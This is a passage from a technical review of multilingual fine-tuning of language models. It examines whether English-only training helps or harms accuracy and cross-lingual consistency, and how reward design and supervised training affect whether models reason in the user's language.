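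The agreement has other possible explanations. The same wrong option may have been tempting in all four languages, which would suggest some shared understanding of the question. The scoring program may also have contributed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the program searches each sentence of a reply for a letter or the text of an option, takes a majority vote, and records "N.A." if it finds nothing. If Lin and colleagues used the same program and counted two "N.A." results as a match, a model that often failed to answer would look consistent. This is probably not the main cause, because many "N.A." results would tend to push a guessing model's accuracy below 25%.

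If the letter explanation is right, part of the measured loss of consistency reflects an improvement. A model that stops defaulting to B and answers based on the question will give more varied answers, some of them right and others wrong in ways that differ between languages. After tuning on Platypus, Gemma's accuracy on Cross-LogiQA rose to 36.4%, and the minimum share of agreement on wrong answers fell from 35.5 points to 11.5.

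The same calculation raises doubts about the Cross-MMLU consistency scores. With Alpaca, shared errors account for at least 23.8 points of Gemma's consistency and at least 7.3 points of Mistral's. Because Mistral's figure is only a minimum, we can't use it to determine how much of the 23-point fall was a loss of useful agreement. A preference for certain answer letters also can't explain every fall in consistency. LLaMA-3's consistency on Cross-XQuAD fell by 4.3 points, although it answered more than 85% of the questions correctly with either dataset, which left few wrong answers that such a preference could explain.

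### What differs between Alpaca and Platypus

Both datasets are in English, so the experiment varies the content of the training data but not its language. It therefore cannot show that training in English caused the lower consistency. Testing that would require training on the same Platypus questions in another language, such as Spanish, or in a mixture of languages. Lin and colleagues later test mixtures, but their CrossIn mixtures add translated Alpaca examples to Platypus, which changes the content as well.

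Content also covers several variables. Alpaca has about twice as many examples, and at 16 examples per update, one pass takes 3,250 updates against roughly 1,560 for Platypus. Yet Platypus has the lower consistency in seven of the nine pairs, so something other than the number of updates must matter more in how English training harms other languages. It could be the difficulty or subject of the questions, or the length of the answers. When Lee and colleagues found near-duplicate questions, they kept the one with the longer answer, expecting it to contain more explanation. Longer answers mean more training on each example, so the number of updates does not measure the amount of training very well.

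Question format is probably the most serious complication for the accuracy results. Platypus includes questions from ReClor, a multiple-choice reading test that requires logical reasoning, and Lee and colleagues added the instruction "Choose A, B, C, or D" to them. All three models made large gains on Cross-LogiQA, which these questions closely resemble, but almost none on Cross-MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. This suggests that Platypus gave the models practice at a particular kind of test, in addition to any improvement in reasoning.

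Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation, though Lee and colleagues did not clearly rule them out. They removed training questions that were too similar to benchmark questions, but the benchmarks they report are ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, so the check may not have covered LogiQA.

Some of Platypus's multiple-choice material could also make consistency harder to measure. For the questions from ScienceQA, Lee and colleagues used long explanations that did not explicitly state the correct option. A model that learns this style may discuss several options without clearly choosing one. If it does so more in Vietnamese than in English, the scoring program could record different answers even when the model's conclusion is the same. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but reading a sample of the replies would quickly show whether it did.

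### Did the models forget anything?

To explain the lower consistency, Lin and colleagues suggest that learning many kinds of knowledge through English "could potentially lead to" the loss of information the model held in other languages. The cautious wording is appropriate because the experiment does not test this explanation.

The main table has no results for the untuned versions of Gemma, Mistral or LLaMA-3, so it doesn't show whether tuning raised or lowered their scores. For example, Mistral's consistency on Cross-MMLU was 43.5% after tuning on Alpaca and 20.2% after tuning on Platypus. If untuned Mistral scored 15%, both datasets raised its consistency. If it scored 60%, both lowered it. If it scored 43.5%, Alpaca changed nothing and only Platypus lowered it.

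The table includes one untuned model, the older LLaMA-7B. Its tuned version was trained on several languages and on translations, so comparing the two does not show the effect of English-only tuning.

The accuracy figures don't settle the matter either, because they are averages over four languages. Mistral's 2.6-point gain on Cross-MMLU could mean a similar gain in every language, or a gain of 14 points in English and a loss of 1.2 points in each of the other three. Only the second would suggest that performance in the other languages had suffered relative to Alpaca.

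The explanation also fits Platypus less well than it first appears. Its 25,000 questions about science and logic do not cover an especially wide range of knowledge, and Alpaca's everyday instructions may well cover more topics. Lee and colleagues kept Platypus small partly on the hypothesis that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining and need only a little tuning data to shape how they use it. If so, Platypus mostly taught the models how to approach problems. That could still damage their abilities in other languages, since weight changes can do harm without adding new facts. But the mechanism would not be English knowledge displacing knowledge in Vietnamese.

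Gao and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models in a case study of Chinese. Base models often fail to give a usable answer to a multiple-choice question, so they showed the model one solved example before each question and restricted its output to the option letters. They report that instruction tuning reduced performance on factual questions. The drop was smaller when the tuning included Chinese, which supports the general worry about English-centric data. But including Chinese hardly improved consistency with English. If forgetting were the main cause of inconsistency, reducing it should have improved consistency too. The evidence is indirect, because the tuned models came from different developers and differed in more than the language of their training data.

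## Does training on English alone raise accuracy in other languages?

Training on English alone usually raises accuracy in other languages if it starts from a base model. Lin and colleagues gave no scores for their models before tuning, so the CrossIn experiments don't show whether accuracy rose. Newer studies compare models before and after English-only training, and most find higher accuracy in languages absent from the training data. The clear losses in these studies all occurred in models that had already been through post-training.

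### 220 training runs from base models

In April 2026, Dhaliwal and colleagues reported the results of 220 supervised fine-tuning runs. They used five base models, three from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family (0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Google's Gemma-3 family (1 and 4 billion). They trained each model separately on every combination of 22 language mixtures and two tasks.

One task was school mathematics, with 10,000 training problems per language and 250 test problems. The other was API calling, which means turning a user's request into an exact software command. The team had an AI model translate an English API-calling dataset of 3,174 training examples, leaving the command names in English. An answer counted as correct only if the command and every detail in it matched.

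The tests were in English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, which was in none of the training mixtures. Training in almost any language raised accuracy in all six languages. In a regression across all results that controlled for model size, task and training languages, base models scored about 11 points lower than fine-tuned ones.

English-only training therefore helped, but English plus one other language usually helped more. The table gives the median gain of bilingual over English-only training, in percentage points, and how often the bilingual model won:

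| Tested in | Mathematics | API calling | Bilingual model better (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | +8.4 | +9.27 | 87.5% (73.9–94.5) |
| Other non-English languages | +1.6 | +3.38 | 74.4% (67.1–80.5) |
| English | +3.4 | +0.88 | 75.0% (59.8–85.8) |

As expected, training on Swahili helps in Swahili. The last row suggests that even a developer who cares only about English should add another language.

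However, the intervals are probably too narrow. The English figure comes from 40 comparisons (five models, two tasks and four added languages), but the whole table uses only ten English-only runs, one for each model and task. Four comparisons therefore share each run, and if that run happened to go badly, all four bilingual models would look better.

### More languages, or just more data?

Dhaliwal and colleagues gave each language in a mixture the same number of examples, so a bilingual run had twice as much data as an English-only one. They kept all the English data because earlier studies had replaced some of it with other languages, and when English scores fell, nobody could tell whether the new languages or the missing English had caused it. The added examples are translations, so they contain no new problems.

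The bilingual models trained for longer than the English-only ones. Each update used 512 examples, so six passes through the English API data took about 35 updates, while a bilingual run took about 71. The team considered six passes enough for every run to converge, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. But if the English-only models were still improving after 35 updates, some of the bilingual gain comes from longer training.

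The choice of checkpoint may also have favoured the bilingual models. The team chose each checkpoint by its average score in the languages of its training mixture, so it chose those from English-only runs by their English scores alone. Keung and colleagues had shown with mBERT that English accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a model to use in other languages.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, tested the effect of data size directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and measured its average accuracy on a mathematics test in eleven languages:

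| Amount of data | English only | With other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | 54.2% | – |
| 2,000 examples | 55.8% | 57.9% (English and Russian) |
| 3,000 examples | 57.1% | 58.4% (English, Russian and French) |

Adding Russian raised accuracy by 3.6 points, while adding the same amount of English raised it by 1.6, a little under half as much. With three times the data, English alone achieved about 70% of the multilingual gain. The advantage of the other languages is still notable because the extra English examples were new problems, while the Russian and French ones were translations of old ones. These proportions come from a different training method and an instruction-tuned model, so they can't be applied directly to the 220 runs, but they suggest that a good part of the bilingual advantage there could be due to extra data. How much non-English data is enough depends on the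 mixture.

### The language of the question and the language of the solution

Bilingual training both shows the model questions in another language and teaches it to write solutions in that language. Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Isolating the Language Shell*. They had a larger model solve about 7,200 school mathematics problems in English and kept the solutions with correct answers. They then made two more versions of each solution with the same steps and equations. One was a full translation into Korean, Chinese or German. The other stayed in English except for names and a few key terms. The question was always in the target language.

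The team trained two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemma-3-4B-PT, on each version separately. All versions improved both models on every test. For Qwen, the accuracies on easier and harder problems were as follows:

| Qwen3-4B-Base | Korean, easier | Korean, harder | Chinese, easier | Chinese, harder | German, easier | German, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.8 | 19.2 | 72.0 | 18.4 | 36.0 | 8.0 |
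| English solutions | 88.8 | 35.2 | 84.0 | 44.4 | 81.2 | 32.0 |
| Translated solutions | 82.8 | 25.6 | 82.4 | 35.2 | 84.0 | 32.4 |
| Mixed solutions | 85.2 | 40.8 | 86.4 | 44.4 | 82.8 | 34.8 |

Translating the solutions did not help, and in Korean and Chinese it seems to have lowered accuracy somewhat. Five differences between versions were statistically significant, all in Qwen, and in each the translated version scored 6.0 to 15.2 points lower. Gemma showed no clear differences, but its scores on the harder problems were so low that the test could easily have missed one.

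The size of the largest gap is uncertain because each test had only 125 problems and the gap fell from 15.2 to 9.8 points with two further training runs. The quality of the translations is a less likely explanation for the gap, because when Kwon and colleagues had the translating model also rewrite the English solutions in English, the score on the harder Korean problems stayed at 35.2%.

Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) found something similar with Swedish medical questions. In *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, they trained two small instruction-tuned models on reasoning written by larger models. Training EuroLLM-1.7B on examples entirely in English raised its accuracy in Swedish from 23.5% to 39.4%. Training it on Swedish questions with English reasoning raised accuracy to 44.5%, but translating the reasoning into Swedish as well raised it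 to only 39.0%. The datasets were almost the same size, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

Both studies suggest that the benefit of adding a language may come from the questions in that language. But training on English solutions teaches the model to write in English. Before training, Qwen's reasoning on the easier Korean problems was 98% Korean. It fell to under 1% Korean after training on English solutions, but stayed at about 99% with translated solutions. A user who needs to read the reasoning would probably prefer the model trained on translated solutions, despite its lower accuracy. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) reports a similar conflict across nine languages. An added stage of reasoning training improved results when the model reasoned in English, but made them worse when it had to reason in the language of the question.

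### Every language gains, but gaps remain

In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on stronger models' solutions to mathematics problems, a form of distillation. The solutions were mostly in English. They then tested the trained models on 100 competition problems in English and eight other languages, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

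Accuracy rose by 4 to 49 points in all 24 combinations of model and non-English language. In Icelandic, for example, Qwen3-8B went from 23% to 72%. Accuracy improved even in Swahili, although the training data contained no Swahili.

Li and colleagues conclude that this training preserves the gaps between languages. They compared a stronger group (Chinese, Spanish, Swedish and Arabic) with a weaker one (Icelandic, Tamil, Urdu and Swahili), and the stronger group stayed ahead in every model. But the size of its lead, which can be calculated from their results, changed a lot:

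| Base model | Lead before, 16 attempts | Lead after, 16 attempts | Lead before, 1 attempt | Lead after, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.0 | 3.8 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 3.3 | 13.3 | 0.5 | 3.4 |

With 16 attempts, the lead shrank by more than half in both Qwen models, but with one attempt it shrank only slightly. The 16-attempt result may therefore overstate the improvement for users, who normally get one answer. The 18-point lead is probably also too high, because the team chose the strong languages using Qwen3-4B's own scores from before training. In DeepSeek-Math the lead grew, but that model started near zero in every language, which left little room for an initial gap.

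After training, Swahili had the lowest score in all three models when they were given 16 attempts. In Alibaba's own released versions of the Qwen models, it also trails the next-lowest language, by 24 points in the 4B model and 17 in the 8B. Li and colleagues suspect the pretraining data is the cause, since Swahili was already weak in the base models. If so, better English training will help Swahili users but won't close the gap with other languages.

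### Distillation into a post-trained model

The results are much less consistent when the model has already learned to follow instructions and reason. *On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (Heo, Hwang and colleagues, August 2026) reports on further training of Qwen3-1.7B, a released model that is already good at mathematics. The model writes out long reasoning before it answers in its "thinking" mode and answers directly in its "non-thinking" mode.

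They used on-policy distillation (OPD). The smaller model, called the student, writes its own answer to a question. A larger model, the teacher, then calculates how probable it finds each token of that answer. The reward for a token is:

OPD reward = log p_teacher − log p_student

The student therefore becomes more likely to use tokens that the teacher rates more highly than it does. A variant called OPD² replaces the student in this formula with the base model from which the teacher came:

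OPD² reward = log p_teacher − log p_teacher's base

OPD² aims to pass on what the teacher learned in post-training, and less of its general style. Suppose the teacher gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3. The OPD reward is ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.69. If the teacher's base model also gave the word 0.6, post-training did not change that probability, so the OPD² reward is zero. If the teacher and student both give a word 0.6 but the base model gave it 0.2, the OPD reward is zero and the OPD² reward is ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.10. Because the OPD² reward doesn't vanish when the student matches the teacher, the method also centres the rewards and uses the original OPD signal as an extra condition.

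Heo and colleagues trained the student either on 100,000 English questions or on 100,000 questions divided equally among English, Korean and Japanese, with the same number of updates. This avoids the problem of bilingual runs having twice the data. The average scores on mathematics tests were:

| Mode and language | Before | English-only OPD | English-only OPD² | Multilingual OPD | Multilingual OPD² |
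|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, English | 47.6 | 63.3 | 66.9 | 61.7 | 65.7 |
| Non-thinking, Korean | 37.4 | 50.1 | 59.3 | 48.7 | 56.5 |
| Non-thinking, Japanese | 55.5 | 62.9 | 66.5 | 62.9 | 65.4 |
| Thinking, English | 70.4 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 71.4 | 73.4 |
| Thinking, Korean | 63.7 | 48.5 | 65.1 | 66.2 | 68.2 |
| Thinking, Japanese | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 71.2 |

In non-thinking mode, English-only training matched or slightly outperformed multilingual training in all three languages. Korean scores rose by almost 22 points with OPD². Some of this gain may come from answer format, because on one of the seven tests, M-MMLU, the original model did worse in English (17.9) than in Korean (27.6), which is odd for a test of knowledge. Without M-MMLU, the Korean gain is still about 19 points.

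In thinking mode, multilingual training was better in every comparison, including in English. English-only OPD lowered the Korean average by 15 points, with losses on all seven tests, while Japanese rose slightly. OPD² used the same questions and avoided the Korean loss, so English data alone can't be the cause.

Heo and colleagues also measured how often the final answer was in the language of the question. With OPD² in thinking mode, the rate in Korean was 97.6% after multilingual training but only 36.1% after English-only training. In Japanese, the rates were 95.2% and 30.8%. A model can therefore score well on Korean questions while answering in English. The paper gives no rates for the original model, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from English-only training reducing the use of Korean and how much from multilingual training increasing it.

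The language of the answer does not by itself explain why Korean accuracy collapsed under English-only OPD. The model kept answering in Korean 83.1% of the time, while in Japanese, where accuracy held up, it kept to the language only 36.9% of the time. But in non-thinking mode, OPD kept a similar share of answers in Korean (83.6%), and accuracy rose by 13 points.

### Does the starting point explain the difference?

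These results suggest that English-only training tends to help base models in other languages and to harm models that have already had a lot of post-training. The claim about base models is well supported. Dhaliwal and colleagues found gains almost everywhere, and Li and colleagues found them in all 24 combinations they tested.

In the most direct comparison, Yang and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the same 1,000 English problems and averaged the results over eleven languages and four tests. The base model improved from 12.0% to 22.5%, a version specialised in mathematics from 12.3% to 19.4%, and the instruction-tuned version from 22.5% to 23.5%. The instruction-tuned version started where the base model ended, so it may have had less left to learn from these problems. Part of the base model's gain could come from better formatting, since the training also rewarded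 well-formed answers in the right language.

For post-trained models, the results of English-only training vary widely:

| Post-trained model | Training method | Tested in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | Eleven languages | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking | OPD² | Korean | 37.4 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | OPD² | Korean | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | OPD | Korean | 63.7 | 48.5 |
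| EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct | SFT | Swedish | 23.5 | 39.4 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct | SFT | Swedish | 23.5 | 14.5 |

Only two of the six post-trained models got worse, so it is too strong to say that post-trained models are harmed in general. The large gains came in models that had been doing badly before. EuroLLM, for instance, had often failed to give a valid answer, and its English score was below chance.

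The two Swedish results came from the same training data, and both models had already been instruction-tuned, so neither factor explains why one improved and the other declined. Molavi and colleagues point out that EuroLLM's pretraining included Swedish. After training on English reasoning, LFM2.5 often started reasoning about a Swedish question and never finished, and its median output grew from 143 tokens to more than 11,000. When the team trained it on English questions with only the correct answers, its Swedish accuracy rose by a point. The loss therefore came from learning long English reasoning, and it may be a poor measure of what the model knows in Swedish.

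In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models with LoRA, each time on one task in one language. On average, scores on the same task in other languages rose by 1.6 points, and by 1.3 when the training language was English. Scores on other tasks fell by 1 to 2 points. Mathematics was the main exception. Training on it lowered mathematics scores in other languages by 3.2 points, and training on factual questions lowered them by almost 16. This fits the hypothesis if these models learned mathematics largely from their earlier post-training, but the study did not test that.

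The training method also affects transfer. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning transfers better to other languages than SFT does. Yang and colleagues also compared publicly available models and saw weak or negative transfer more often after SFT, especially in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, although the models differed in other ways. SFT produced the gains in the 220 runs, so it isn't harmful in itself. The risk seems greatest when SFT teaches a capable model to imitate solutions worse than its own.

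Li and colleagues' SFT raised the Qwen3-4B base model's success rate on English competition problems, with one attempt per problem, from about 10% to 37%, while the released model solved 69%. Training the released model to imitate the same kind of solutions could well lower its accuracy. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* reports that English-only SFT did lower the released model's English correctness, from 86.2% to 74.5% on a different set of problems, so the harm in that case was not specific to other languages.

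## Does the model still reason and answer in the user's language?

A model's accuracy in Spanish can rise even if it stops reasoning in Spanish, because a correct number earns full marks whatever language the model reasoned in.

*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, an audit of Alibaba's Qwen3 models from September 2026, measures this hidden loss. The team gave the models 70 competition problems in each language and collected 16 responses to every problem. It translated the whole prompt, including an instruction to reason entirely in the user's language. A response counts as delivered (J) only if it passes three checks:

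J = C ∧ L ∧ T

A response meets C if its final answer is correct. It meets L if at least half of its reasoning is in the requested language, according to a program that removes formulas and identifies the language of up to 60 segments. It meets T if it finishes within 24,576 tokens without getting stuck in a loop.

In one problem, Mrs. Jones fills three glasses with orange juice but has only enough left to fill a third of the fourth. To make all four equal, she must pour 1/6 of a glass from each full one into the fourth. The released Qwen3-4B got this right in Spanish, French and Arabic, but it reasoned in English each time, so none of the three responses counts as delivered.

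### Solved but not delivered

The table gives the percentage of problems that the released models solved, and the percentage they delivered, in at least one of 16 attempts:

| Language | 4B solved | 4B delivered | 8B solved | 8B delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Chinese | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Russian | 85.7 | 85.7 | 91.4 | 61.4 |
| Spanish | 91.4 | 1.4 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
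| French | 92.9 | 0.0 | 92.9 | 0.0 |
| Arabic | 91.4 | 0.0 | 92.9 | 0.0 |
| Average without English | 90.6 | 35.7 | 92.6 | 30.6 |

The 35.7% average combines languages at opposite extremes. Qwen3-4B responds in the user's language on every problem it solves in Chinese and Russian, but on almost none in the other three languages. Further tests in Icelandic, Swedish, Swahili, Tamil and Urdu produced only one correct response in the user's language, from the 8B model on a Swahili problem. A larger model does not necessarily do better. When asked to reason in Russian, the 4B model did so 99.2% of the time and the 8B model only 34.6%.

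Instructions about which language to reason in had little effect. When given a problem in English and asked to reason in Chinese, the 4B model never did, although it almost always reasons in Chinese when the problem is in Chinese.

These figures describe only the reasoning. The audit did not score the language of the reply Qwen3 writes afterward, so someone who asked in Spanish may still have received a Spanish explanation. Replies can switch language too, as in Heo and colleagues' English-only distillation, but a low delivery score shows only that users can't read how the model reached its answer.

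### Translated solutions restore the language but cause loops

The team then fine-tuned the 4B model on 43,218 worked solutions in six languages. The originals were in English, and a larger Qwen model translated most of them. Across the five main non-English languages, language adherence rose from 39.8% to 99.4%, and the share of problems delivered within 16 attempts rose from 35.7% to 84.6%.

But the share of unfinished responses also rose, from 4.7% to 21.1%, mainly because the model got stuck in loops. On the orange juice problem, it began reasoning correctly in Arabic, then repeated one sentence 442 times until it reached the token limit. In English, unfinished responses became rarer. Flaws in the translations can't fully explain the loops, because SFT on English solutions alone also produced more of them in Chinese and Russian.

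Correctness in English also dropped, from 86.2% to 74.1%, after multilingual SFT. These figures seem to count only finished responses; over all responses, the drop was 8.8 points. Mixing languages does not appear to be the cause, because English-only SFT had almost the same effect (74.5%), and SFT on any one of the other five languages left correctness between 73.7% and 76.2%. However, these controls used smaller batches and fewer than 10,000 examples each, so mixing could still lower correctness slightly.

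All these runs drew on the same pool of solutions, about 18.5% of which had a wrong final answer. The team doubts that these errors explain the drop, since the 8B model had a similar drop after training on a version filtered for correctness. The team suggests instead that training on the new solutions overwrote part of what Qwen3 had learned in its earlier, extensive training on mathematics.

English-only SFT did not make the model switch to English when it was asked questions in Chinese or Russian. It solved fewer problems in those languages, but every correct answer was still in the language of the question. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, the model almost stopped reasoning in Korean, but the training data paired Korean questions with English solutions, which directly teaches a model to switch.

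### Three ways to reward an answer

Starting from the multilingual SFT model, the team tried reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each response with that prediction, whereas GRPO compares responses with one another. The team used three reward formulas:

R_corr = C

R_add = 0.7C + 0.3ℓ

R_gate = C × (0.7 + 0.3ℓ)

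C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The language score ℓ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the reasoning is in the requested language. For a correct answer with a language score of 0.5, the additive formula gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the gated formula gives 1 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.85. The two differ only when the answer is wrong. Four possible responses to an Arabic problem would earn:

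| Response | Correctness only | Additive | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in Arabic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, in English | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, in Arabic | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong, in English | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the model solves a problem 80% of the time in English and 60% of the time in Arabic. With the correctness reward, the average reward is 0.8 in English and 0.6 in Arabic, so training favours English. With the gated reward, the English average falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the Arabic average stays at 0.6, so training favours Arabic. If the success rate in Arabic were below 56%, training would favour English even with the gated reward. A bonus of this size might therefore be too small for a language in which the model is much weaker.

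The additive reward encourages Arabic more strongly, but it also rewards wrong answers. Fluent Arabic responses that are always wrong receive 0.3, as much as English reasoning that is right 43% of the time receives on average.

The results for the 4B model, averaged over the five non-English languages, were:

| Stage | Correct, one attempt | In requested language | Unfinished | Delivered, one attempt | Delivered within 16 |
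|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.2 | 39.8 | 4.7 | 28.6 | 35.7 |
| Multilingual SFT | 61.4 | 99.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 84.6 |
| RL, correctness only | 60.5 | 8.7 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 15.4 |
| RL, additive then gated | 60.1 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 60.0 | 81.7 |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning nearly eliminated unfinished responses, but the model trained for correctness alone went back to English. Its accuracy on this test was about the same as that of the model that kept to the requested language.

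There is strong evidence for the language bonus but weaker evidence for gating it. The team used the additive reward for the first 200 steps, then switched to the gated one in the same run because wrong responses were receiving 44% to 82% of the reward at the recorded points in training. Yet the model succeeded on 83.4% of problems within 16 attempts before the switch and 81.7% after it. The team also halved the maximum response length for the gated phase, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the reward.

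The share of single attempts that the model delivered stayed at 60% after reinforcement learning. Most of the responses that had looped now finished with a wrong answer. These take less compute, but a confident wrong answer may mislead the user more than an obvious failure.

At the SFT stage, the repair raised single-attempt delivery by 64.5 points in Spanish and French but lowered it by 16.5 points in Chinese and 7.9 in Russian, where the released model had already used the right language. These results come from one model family, 70 mathematics problems and one run per setting.

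### Why a reward for correctness can favour English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) named this return to English "cross-lingual collapse". The team trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B Instruct with GRPO on school math problems in Ukrainian. The share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from about 83% to 0.3%, while accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. Most of the change happened between training steps 100 and 250.

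The mechanism works without an explicit preference for English. Suppose a group contains six Ukrainian answers, one of them correct, and two English answers, both correct. The average reward is 3/8. Both English answers score above it, so training makes them more likely, while five of the six Ukrainian answers score below it. The next group will probably contain more English answers, which gives training more chances to reinforce English.

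How strongly this happens varies a lot by model and language. OLMo2-1B, a small model trained mostly on English, collapsed in all five languages tested. Llama collapsed in Ukrainian but not in Thai, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did the reverse, so scarce training text in a language does not reliably predict a collapse. A model can also make large gains without switching to English. Llama's accuracy in Thai rose by 16.3 points, almost as much as in Ukrainian, while 84% of the words in its reasoning remained Thai.

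Harder problems make a collapse more likely. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 94% of its words in Korean when it trained on the school problems, but only 14.5% when the training also included more difficult ones. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that models that are already trained also keep to some languages less often as the problems they are given get harder.

Several changes prevented most of the drift away from Ukrainian. Lowering the sampling temperature during training from 1.0 to 0.8, which makes the model choose unlikely words less often, kept the share of Ukrainian at 81%, with 65.6% accuracy. Training on four languages at once kept it at 80%, with 63.5% accuracy. These accuracies were 5 to 7 points below the collapsed model's but about 10 points or more above the starting point. Rewarding the model for using Ukrainian also worked, but accuracy again rose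 less than in the collapsed model.

### Greek, and training pairs matched by language

A model trained with a correctness reward can keep reasoning in a language other than English. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught a Qwen model to reason in Greek, then trained it with a reward for correctness, answer format and finishing on time, but not for language. The model then reasoned in Greek on 98.2% of questions, about the same as before the reward training.

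The Greek run was small, with 16,000 sampled responses at a temperature of 0.7, while the correctness-only run in the Qwen3 audit used about 179,000 at a temperature of 1.0. Both models started out using the requested language more than 97% of the time, so a high starting rate does not prevent drift by itself. A longer Greek run at a higher temperature might have drifted too.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on four models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model reasoned mostly in a mixture of English and Greek, and none of its 1,000 attempts at Greek questions produced a reasoning trace that was at least 90% Greek. After fine-tuning, the four released models reasoned in Greek on 97.4% to 98.1% of Greek questions.

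A Qwen model trained only on Greek reasoning still used English for English questions, but when asked to reason in English about a Greek question, it never switched in 1,000 cases. The model was then retrained on problems in both languages, each paired with a solution in the same language. After that, it followed the instruction 44.8% of the time.

The matched recipe reliably produces a model that reasons in the language of the question, but it does not reliably make the model obey the instruction. After training on matched pairs, OpenAI's model complied 62.5% of the time, compared with 95% after the Greek-only recipe, and both NVIDIA models complied 0% of the time. A later round of reinforcement learning with a reward for obeying the instruction raised Qwen's compliance from 44.8% to 53.9%, while a control run with random rewards had no such effect.

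It is unclear whether learning to reason in Greek reduced accuracy. The matched Qwen model scored 73.7% on the Greek benchmark, compared with 80.6% before fine-tuning. But three runs of one recipe that differed only in their random seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider spread than the apparent loss. Some of the loss also came from the model leaving out the requested answer line, which it did on 24% of questions. After reinforcement learning reduced this to 2.5%, the score was 77.2%.

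### How much accuracy does it cost to avoid English?

How much accuracy a model loses by reasoning in the user's language seems to depend mostly on whether it has practiced reasoning in that language. The largest losses come from forcing it to do so without any training. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this by starting the model's reasoning with a sentence, in the user's language, saying it would think in that language. With a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this raised the share of reasoning in the requested language from 46% to 98% on competition problems, but accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On easier school problems, accuracy rose slightly. Without the added sentence, the model sometimes defaulted to a language other than English. When asked to think in Japanese about a Japanese question, it usually thought in Chinese.

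Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used the same technique on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. Forcing the language lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in Yoruba from 26% to 8%. That is far below chance, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. But forcing the language raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65% to 75% in Hindi and from 51% to 62% in Bengali.

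After training, the gap between reasoning in English and reasoning in the language of the question is much smaller. In their August 2026 study of GRPO, Dobler and colleagues compared rewards for each, using nine models and 11 training languages. A correct answer received a reward of 1, plus up to 0.5 for its format and 0.5 for its language. Incorrect answers received no language bonus. Models rewarded for reasoning in English scored an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model. The difference was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

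These averages leave out some of the hardest cases. A reward can only reinforce reasoning that sometimes occurs, so the team used the native-language reward only where at least 2.5% of the model's initial reasoning was in that language. This threshold excluded most languages for the post-trained Qwen3 models. A developer who wanted Spanish reasoning from one of those models would probably have to start with SFT, as the audit's team did.

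Some individual combinations were also much worse than the average. Rewarding Swahili reasoning in Google's gemma-3-1b-it lowered its accuracy on easy Swahili mathematics problems, while rewarding English reasoning on the same problems raised it. The study used one seed per setting, so single results like this are less reliable than the averages.

A model trained to reason in one language can also respond in that language when asked questions in others. When asked questions in languages it had not trained on, one such model used its training language for 51% of its responses and the language of the question for only 35%. Training on all 11 languages together largely solved this.

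Some losses came from the language of the training problems, not the language of the reasoning. Even when rewarded for reasoning in English, the post-trained Qwen3-4B lost an average of 15.7 points on hard mathematics in the language it trained on and 20.7 points in other languages. Training on English problems mostly avoided these losses. Replacing English training problems with translations could therefore harm a capable model, even if it is free to reason in English.

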